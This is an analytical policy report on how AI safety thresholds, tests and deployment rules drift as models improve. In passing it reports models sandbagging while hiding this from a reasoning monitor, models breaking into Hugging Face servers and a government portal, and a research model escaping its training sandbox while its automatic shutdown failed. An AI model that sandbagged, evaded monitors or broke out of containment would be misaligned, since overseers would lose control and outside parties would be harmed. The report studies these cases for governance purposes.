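### Whether to lower the number or raise it

Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma in updating a compute threshold. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities take less compute than before. But progress also allows more developers to build models with those abilities. That is a reason to raise the threshold, because a lower one would impose costs on start-ups and universities and give the regulator many more models to oversee.

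In the example where g is 3, a state would have to cut its threshold from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years to keep covering the dangerous ability. That is lower than the EU's threshold, which already covers dozens of models.

Training would also be much cheaper by then. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. Together with a g of 3, this would reduce the chip rental for the example from $70 million to about $1 million in three years, which many companies and universities could afford.

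Cheaper chips let more people train a model with 10^26 operations, but they don't make that model more dangerous. Heim and Koessler think the EU Act may confuse wider access with greater danger, because it lists "increased hardware efficiency" next to algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold. A regulator could still raise the threshold when chips get cheaper, to spare small developers, but it would be accepting more risk.

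The danger of a given ability can change as well. If software companies use AI to fix most of the flaws in their products, a model's ability to find such flaws may do less harm in a few years than it would now. For this reason, Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a regulator might need to lower the threshold. Regulators may have good reason to raise the threshold if they learn that many of the models it covers are harmless.

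Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The European Commission can change the threshold but had not committed to doing so by April 2026.

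The EU threshold fairly clearly meets the criteria for drift. Its purpose is on record, the growth of training compute has changed which models it covers, and the Commission has not updated it, though it could. However, this drift has mostly added models, so it is weak evidence that the public has lost protection. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would relieve many companies of obligations, but it would also give regulators less time before models trained with compute below the threshold could have a dangerous ability.

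### The $500 million revenue threshold

Regulators who rely on a single compute threshold must use it both to identify dangerous models and to spare small developers. The American states have partly separated these tasks by adding a revenue test, so they could lower the compute threshold without imposing the most expensive duties on small companies.

The revenue threshold is also a fixed number, and political bargaining strongly influenced its level. According to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis, a committee first added a $100 million test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents.

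The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state then replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. A laboratory funded by investors might spend billions of dollars on training before it sells anything, which would have made it a large developer under the original test. Under the new one, it has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it does not need a safety framework.

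Inflation will slowly push more companies over the revenue threshold. At 3% a year, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. Growth in the AI industry will probably bring in companies much faster. But the revenue test applies only to developers that have also passed the compute threshold, so neither trend extends the law to models below it. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if better methods have made that model as dangerous as one trained with far more.

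Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern that SB 53's thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A company with $501 million in revenue must write a framework and follow it, while a company with $499 million does not have to. This difference gives companies near the threshold some reason to stay below it, although few are likely to give up much revenue to avoid these duties.

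### What training compute leaves out

Even a threshold set at the right level today would miss some of what makes models dangerous. Many models can now work on a question for longer before they answer, which uses more compute and often gives better results. Barnett describes this as a way, besides training, to increase a model's abilities. None of the four laws counts the compute a model uses when it runs, so a model below the threshold could perform like a larger one if its users are willing to pay for the extra compute. Barnett adds that dangerous results may require so much compute that only large data centers can supply it, which would limit who can get those results.

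Compute thresholds can also miss distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of a large one. They gain some of the large model's abilities with much less training compute. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, but the amended definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. The EU Act handles distillation somewhat better because its recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward the total, whereas the state definitions do not mention such data.

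All four laws count the compute used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. But fine-tuning adds little to the total even when it changes the model a lot. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations on main training and another 1% on fine-tuning. The total is 5.05 × 10^25, about half of the states' threshold. If the fine-tuning and other late improvements are worth a fivefold increase in compute, the model performs as if its main training had taken 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

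Heim and Koessler partly answer this. Developers improve their larger models in the same ways, so a small model is unlikely to overtake models trained with vastly more compute. They suggest that regulators judge finished systems when choosing a threshold and set it about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. The lower threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover more harmless models.

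The state laws apply only to models "designed for generality of output", so they exclude specialized biological models regardless of how much compute those models use. Heim and Koessler note that biological tools usually need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. They are unsure whether a compute threshold would work for these tools, because training data quality matters more and there is little research on how the tools' abilities grow with compute.

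### A first filter and its weak point

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 against relying on compute thresholds. According to Heim and Koessler, Hooker argues that training compute is a questionable measure of risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. The figures above support much of this. A regulator cannot keep a threshold at the same level of danger without knowing g, and published estimates of it differ 20-fold.

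Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk and that thresholds will need updating. They argue that a threshold is still useful as a first filter to select models for closer study, and that tests of what each model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs. Regulators already work this way in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level, and does a more thorough assessment only if it is.

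This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold. In the EU, a company can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The state laws lack this exception, but they mostly require disclosure and let each company choose its own safeguards. Covering a harmless model by mistake takes some money and staff time.

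Using a compute threshold as a first filter works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because it excludes them before anyone tests them. In the EU, the Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk using other criteria, including its number of users and the quality of its training data. In the three American states, a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a frontier model, whatever it can do. Hooker's objection therefore applies more strongly to the state laws than to the EU Act.

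California's legislators knew about this gap when they passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). They wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They also described the law's aim as tracking the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. By that standard, a single dangerous model from a small company would not be enough to show that SB 53 had drifted. The case for drift would be much stronger if such models became common and the legislature still did not change the law.

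## Capability thresholds, tests and safeguards that stay fixed while models improve

A capability threshold avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold because it names the dangerous ability itself, so nobody has to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress to keep it accurate. If better training methods let a developer build an expert hacking model with 10^24 operations, the model would be far below California's threshold of 10^26. It would still fit OpenAI's description of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. An enormous model that cannot hack would be above California's threshold but would not fit OpenAI's description.

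The drawback of a capability threshold is that someone has to measure the capability. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but the only way to learn whether a model can break into a hardened browser is to have it try. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. The wording of a capability threshold can therefore stay accurate for years while its tests, comparisons and safeguards become outdated.

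### Tests that every model passes

Companies use many of their tests to rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI sets a cutoff score for each automated test in advance. A model that scores below the cutoff probably lacks the ability, but one that scores above it may lack it too, because the tests measure easier stand-ins for the ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, acknowledges that scoring above the cutoff does not prove that a model has reached the capability threshold.

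An invented example shows what happens as models improve. Experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Any model with that ability would pass a certain test, and so would 5% of models without it. If the new model fails, the experts can rule the ability out. If it passes, the chance rises to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%

Two years later every new model passes, including the harmless ones, and researchers call such a test saturated. A pass now leaves the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, the same as before the test.

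Many tests have become too easy to distinguish the strongest models. Cybench is a set of exercises from hacking competitions, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's cyber tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the exercises and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all of them, so Cybench cannot show which of the two is the better hacker.

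OpenAI's hacking exercises lasted little longer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, its best model scored 76% on them in November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, reports that the company has since retired the exercises as saturated. The company also retired a second test it had used to assess the High threshold in cybersecurity.

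| Test | Score that OpenAI treats as a warning | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

These are OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold in biology, and it is considering retiring the last two because they are saturated. It has also become harder to tell what a model knows from the test of hands-on knowledge, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions. Astra refused so many that its score could be on either side of the warning level, depending on how OpenAI counts the refusals.

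A perfect score can also be misleading. OpenAI suspected this of Astra's 100% on the public test of whether models can turn known flaws into attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, well-known flaw in the same software and used that instead.

Companies can write harder tests, but some of these do not last either. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI used for the first time with Astra, measures whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Given four attempts at each problem, Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test from an outside company, Irregular, leaves more room to measure improvement, since Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and none of the seven hardest.

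The best replacement for a saturated test may be an attack on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. This kind of test is slow and expensive, but it measures almost exactly what the threshold describes. It also gets harder by itself as the browser's makers fix flaws.

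### Who decides when the tests cannot

When tests stop being informative, people have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic was deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 could work autonomously enough on AI research to need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. According to the model's system card, as quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), most of the automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy".

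According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic instead relied on a survey of its own employees. It released the model with the lower-level ASL-3 safeguards and promised a report on the risk of sabotage. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but thought the system for making it had "broken down", and said every other company's system was worse.

The employees may well have been right, since they use the model every day and know what research work involves. But they work for the company that wants to sell it, and an outsider cannot rerun a survey of their opinions the way another laboratory can rerun a test.

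*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* quotes a similar admission by Anthropic about hacking, from the same system card: "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". That looks slightly overstated, because Opus 4.6 scored only 66% on one of the tests, CyberGym. The essay's more important complaint is that Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking at any safety level, so even a perfect test could not have triggered stricter safeguards.

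OpenAI has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under this approach, a saturated test makes a framework stricter, because more models get the stronger safeguards, including some that will not need them. The same test weakens a framework that assumes a model is below the threshold until somebody proves otherwise. A framework should therefore specify what happens when tests are inconclusive, since this will happen more often as models improve.

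Saturation counts as policy drift only if a better test is available and the company does not adopt it. Changing tests is easier than changing a law. OpenAI's framework describes abilities and leaves the choice of tests to the company, so OpenAI could replace its hacking tests without amending the framework. For biology, it has replaced two of its three tests for the Critical threshold and added another. OpenAI finds it hard to decide which scores on the new tests should count as a warning, and it set preliminary levels after consulting outside experts.

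### Comparing each model with the last one

Some rules are based only on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. This makes sense for a single release. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, withholding an equally capable model protects hardly anyone. But each model a company releases becomes one of the existing models, which makes the test easier for the next one to pass.

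In this invented example, the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack starts at 1%. A rule lets a company release any model that adds no more than 1 percentage point to the chance at the time of release. Five models each add 0.8 points.

| Release | Chance before | Added by this model | Chance after | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0% | 0.8 | 1.8% | 0.8 |
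| Model 2 | 1.8% | 0.8 | 2.6% | 1.6 |
| Model 3 | 2.6% | 0.8 | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| Model 4 | 3.4% | 0.8 | 4.2% | 3.2 |
| Model 5 | 4.2% | 0.8 | 5.0% | 4.0 |

All five releases comply with the rule, but the chance of a catastrophe has risen fivefold. If the rule had limited the increase since the start to 1 point, only the first model would have passed.

A limit on the percentage by which each model may raise the existing risk would be worse over time, because the increases compound. If each model raises the risk by 38%, five models also raise it about fivefold, but ten raise it about 25-fold.

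The example assumes that each model adds risk. If the fifth model had no new capabilities and its safeguards were as good as the fourth's, it would add very little. But companies usually release a new model because it can do more.

OpenAI fixes the year of comparison in some of its capability definitions, so the baseline stays the same as new models come out. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For AI research, the comparison is with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. These comparisons become harder to make over time, because a proper experiment needs a comparison group that works without any recent AI.

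However, the strength of the safeguards OpenAI requires can depend on what other companies do. Its internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning similarly capable models from other companies and what is publicly known about their safeguards. If a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, the framework also provides that OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that ability. It may do so only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

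Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2024 and 2025 had a similar clause. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little risk itself. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic could use its clause earlier than OpenAI could use its own, and the clause did not require Anthropic to stay more careful than the other developer.

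Such clauses build drift into the rule, because when a rival's behavior changes, the company may protect the public less without amending the text. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards must stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a careless rival's safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could meet the last condition with safeguards that stop 60%. Whether the other conditions would prevent this depends on OpenAI's own estimate of the effect on overall risk.

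The argument for these clauses is that attackers will use the least protected model anyway, so a careful company that keeps expensive safeguards loses customers to the careless one and prevents few attacks. It is strongest when the rival's model is just as good and easy to get. It is weaker if the rival's model is less capable, or if the authorities might soon force the rival to fix its safeguards. If they do, the careful company will have removed its own protection shortly before it mattered again.

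A company can also compare a new model with its own earlier ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model was no more advanced than Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks from releasing it remained low. The comparison is good evidence about the new model's abilities but weaker evidence about its risks, because Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders. A model with the same abilities could be considerably more dangerous if it were available to the general public.

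### Security that stays the same while attackers improve

A model's safeguards include security against theft of its weights, since a thief could remove the model's other safeguards. Security standards often name the kind of attacker a company must be able to stop. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published a scale with five security levels. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard of 2025 covered criminal groups and corporate spies but excluded the most sophisticated state attackers.

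A standard like this becomes harder to meet as attackers improve, even if nobody changes its wording. If criminal gangs get better tools, a company needs better defenses to keep stopping them. But a company builds and checks its defenses at a particular time. If it built them to stop the gangs of 2025 and never tests them against those of 2027, it may believe that it still meets the standard when it does not.

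The categories of attacker in a policy can also freeze, in Hackett's sense. Suppose a company's policy covers attacks by gangs but not by states, and a gang later uses AI to carry out attacks that only a state could have managed when the company wrote the policy. The company could read the policy as requiring it to stop this gang, because the gang is not a state, or as excusing it from doing so, because the gang has the abilities of one. The first reading could make security far more expensive, so the company has a reason to prefer the second.

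OpenAI set up 22 challenges to test how well models could attack software similar to parts of its internal systems, such as programs that read files or control outgoing network traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol broke through in one challenge and Astra in ten. Both models faced the same software, so the difference comes entirely from the attacker. OpenAI has further barriers around this software and does not rely on it alone, but a company that had tested only with Sol would have greatly overestimated how well the software would hold against the next model.

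Attacks are also getting cheaper. Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol, assuming the same price for a given amount of text. An attacker with a fixed budget could then afford about three times as many successes.

Some safeguards have to work against the model itself. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can use a second program to check that reasoning for signs of bad behavior. OpenAI told two models, Sol and Astra, to do badly on purpose on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was present but did not tell it to evade detection, Astra did not hide what it was doing.

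A model's ability to hide its reasoning is a problem for capability thresholds as well as for monitoring. A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model is trying to do well, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if Astra secretly held back. Nobody has shown that Astra holds back unprompted. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of safety when the model can hide its reasoning.

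Defenders can use better models too. OpenAI had Astra write repairs for the flaws it found in the browser and operating system, and reported the flaws to the software's makers. Whether a fixed defense gets weaker overall therefore depends partly on who gets the new model first. For this reason, OpenAI gave selected testers early access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the restrictions will also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

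A decline in protection is harder to notice when a security standard doesn't specify which attackers the defenses should stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's security program mainly through certifications, such as ISO 27001, and a list of protective measures. Certifications of this kind show that a company manages security systematically, but not which attackers it can stop, so an outsider could not tell from the certificate whether attackers had overtaken the defenses.

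### Astra and the threshold that still applied

Astra is the best evidence that a fixed capability threshold can keep working as models improve, because OpenAI delayed its own product when the model neared the Critical level. The strength of this evidence depends on whether OpenAI kept the definition of that level unchanged and whether other events contributed to the delay.

The definition had not changed since April 2025. OpenAI used the same wording in the highest cyber tier of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, in its announcements of August 7 and September 1, and in Astra's system card.

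But OpenAI had changed the definition before that. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first part required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The second part, about carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal, has stayed the same. Replacing "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems" made the Critical level much easier to reach. Astra would almost certainly not have met the first part of the 2023 definition, because Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. OpenAI explained its finding using the first part of the current definition, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the 2023 wording, the company would probably have had to rely on the second part instead.

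OpenAI emphasizes that the framework dates from December 2023, which makes the rule look older than it was. The wording that OpenAI applied to Astra was 16 months old and came from a revision that made the rule stricter. Open revision therefore probably contributed to the result.

OpenAI also interpreted the current wording strictly, though it did not define "many" or "hardened". Its experts had seen Astra break into one browser and one operating system. Irregular had found serious flaws in phones and cloud databases but had not succeeded against the best-protected targets. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that these were not yet "many hardened" systems. OpenAI's experts let Astra use up to 64 helper agents in their tests, which may be one reason they got stronger results than Irregular did.

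On August 7, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it began to monitor everything the model did with tools, including in training, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It later encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra to pass tests of its behavior before employees could use it.

These measures raised computing costs and delayed work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. On August 18, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra remained paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. The training run restarted on August 28.

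OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra's test results and its models' break-in at Hugging Face. It also paused some training for two weeks because of the break-in. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have done if Astra had approached the threshold without that incident. The clearest effect of the threshold itself is the additional monitoring that OpenAI required on August 7, because the company tied it directly to the finding about Astra.

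The framework was less useful for deciding what to do next. For Critical models, the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI had not written in advance. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced in August that the framework would have to "evolve" and was still working on this after Astra's release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, describes early guidelines for documenting that a training run is safe and notes that a framework to codify them is still in progress.

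It is debatable whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt, because some work on Astra continued throughout August. In OpenAI's defense, it did not conclude that Astra was Critical until September 1, and it let work continue only where its new security requirements were in place. But one could object that OpenAI was writing the standard while developing the model that had to meet it, which the instruction seems designed to prevent.

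OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. It released the model two days later, on September 3, less than four weeks after first raising the alarm. Some evidence for the safeguards is encouraging. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that never failing in such tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

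OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards for weeks, so the quick release does not show that they were inadequate. But another company could accept weaker safeguards under the same definition, and its framework would look identical to OpenAI's.

The threshold will also be less useful for the models that come after Astra. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that Critical is the top level of OpenAI's framework. A model that hacks far better than Astra will get the same label, so crossing the threshold will no longer signal a change. Unless OpenAI adds a higher level, the protection will depend on how strictly the company interprets "sufficiently minimized" each time.

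## Rules that apply at release when the risk begins earlier

OpenAI's Critical capability threshold applies during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", but its High threshold applies only when OpenAI wants to deploy a model. If "deploy" means releasing a model to the public, OpenAI's staff could use a model that had reached the High threshold for months before the threshold required anything.

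The word "deployment" has no settled meaning. Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. The EU's AI Act relies mostly on two older legal terms, "placing on the market" and "putting into service". *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe enough, uses a broader definition that includes both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks. An agent that a developer uses only internally, to write its software, is therefore deployed under the paper's definition but not under California's. Usage varies even within one company, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company deploys externally and, in some cases, internally.

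"Deployment" is a good candidate for categorical freezing, in which a rule's definition stays fixed while the things it covers change. Many AI rules impose their main duties at release, but more of the risk now arises earlier.

### Why rules start at release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this habit to ordinary product law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, that the danger comes from use outside the company, and that legal duties should begin when the product enters the market. These assumptions worked reasonably well for early language models. A model that only returned text could do little harm while a few researchers typed questions into it. Release brought far more users, including people who wanted to misuse it.

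Regulators in some other industries start earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must send regulators their trial protocols before they test a drug on people.

AI companies now give models much more to do internally. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, who said AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

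Models also act during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scores well. If the tasks involve operating a computer, the model takes a huge number of actions that nobody checks individually, before it has had the safety training and reviews that precede release. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than customers get. OpenAI's example is a team of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (as reported in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

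There is a reasonable case for lighter rules inside a company. The company knows its employees and controls their equipment, so it has less reason to fear deliberate misuse. It also needs models without the usual refusals so that it can measure what they can do. But trustworthy employees offer little protection when a model does something nobody asked for.

### What the rules require before release

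| Rule | Training and testing | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers must notify the Commission when they know a model will cross the compute threshold; most research and testing is exempt | Probably covered in some cases, but disputed | Full duties, including a detailed report on the model |
| California SB 53 | No separate duties | Large developers must manage the risks and send the state quarterly summaries | Developers must publish basic facts about the model |
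| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | No separate duties | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| OpenAI's April 2025 framework | Safeguards from Critical | Safeguards from Critical, or from High if "deploy" includes internal use | Safeguards from High |

The EU Act is the hardest of these to interpret. It covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its "own use". Under recital 97, if a company builds its own general-purpose model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market. The recital then exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The first and last of these provisions would therefore cover a frontier model that only a company's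 programmers use, while the second would exempt it.

Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties. The Act's binding text excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. In December 2025 Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for dangerous behavior, concluded that internal models are "not obviously" within the Act's scope, though it found four readings of the Act that could include them. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it outside the Act. Kwon and Casper also lean towards the view that the Act covers internal models, because the exemption for scientific research applies only to systems that a company develops and uses solely for research. An AI model that runs experiments and also writes code for commercial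 products would have trouble meeting this condition.

Even if the Act covers internal use, regulators will learn less about internal systems than about released ones. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, calls for a detailed report on a model only when the developer places that model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that the main document for internal systems is the company's general safety framework. Developers must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide which changes are material. The duty to report serious incidents is broader, because it applies throughout a model's life.

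SB 53 covers internal use of frontier models as well as their release, but its requirements for internal use are vague. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" internally. The law does not define "extensively" or specify which changes to a model require a new assessment between quarterly summaries. Companies can keep retraining an internal model or connecting it to new tools without issuing a new version, so a summary could be out of date within weeks.

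SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents does not depend on release either, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model could break into another company's servers without meeting either condition.

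*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach that trusts companies to manage risks and lets the government verify their claims. For internal use, verification looks like the weaker part. Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data, and they find no independent way to check those summaries. New York's law has the same problem, but it requires developers to register, so the state will at least know which companies to ask.

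The clearest example of a rule that applies only at release is a proposed one, the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require officials to evaluate models for loss of control and "scheming behavior", but Kwon and Casper find that the government could enforce it only when a company releases a system. The bill's sponsors introduced it on September 29, 2025, the same day California's governor signed SB 53.

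Company frameworks covered more than release from the start. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the first three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, typically called for tests during training as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. Anthropic's 2024 policy included employees among the users its deployment safeguards had to consider. Open revisions of such policies prevent drift. For example, Google DeepMind extended some of its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments in September 2025, as models became more useful for AI research.

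### Two incidents before release

During OpenAI's internal hacking tests, its models broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July 2026. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reported that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also reached production credentials and some internal data.

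OpenAI initially said that one of the models involved was "pre-release". In August, it reported that a research model intended only for internal use had played the largest part. A rule that begins at release would never have applied to that model. OpenAI's own thresholds probably did not require safeguards for it during the test either, because the High threshold applies on deployment and OpenAI did not identify its first Critical model, Astra, until September.

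But OpenAI isolated the models for its hacking test without needing a rule to require it, and the isolation failed. The company admitted it could have responded earlier if it had acted on some early signals. A law covering internal tests might have forced OpenAI to check its controls more carefully, but OpenAI could also have complied using controls it wrongly believed were sound.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in which their models had hacked real systems during testing before deployment.

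The incident also shows how little outsiders can see. When a company releases a model, users, researchers and journalists can report what it does. Here the first public news came from the victim, which knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose model it was. OpenAI had treated the matter as a security incident since July 5, and Axios reported its admission on July 21. In another case, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, but the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

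After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to prevent it. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

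OpenAI then paused training, evaluation, and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It added two independent layers of blocking and decided to start a new training run with better alignment instead of resuming the old one. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

Even if the rules extended "deployment" to internal use, they could have missed both of these incidents. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use within the company, and they distinguish it from development, when the system is not yet in operation. OpenAI was testing its models in July and training one in September, so both incidents happened during development.

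### OpenAI's controls for research, internal use and release

OpenAI moved its own rules to an earlier stage of development. The guidelines it issued in September would require safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. On October 23, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer give frontier models internet access during training.

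In November, OpenAI set out controls for three stages in a document that 日本時事新聞 describes in detail. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models offline, inside several barriers, and has its strongest models continually try to get past them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically stops the job. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs.

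That addresses the failure in September, when the model could have been online for almost three hours. With the same 15-minute delay in detection and a working automatic stop, that time would have been about 16 minutes. A capable model can do a lot in 16 minutes, and most of that time is the wait for an alert, so faster detection would now help much more than reducing the 35 seconds.

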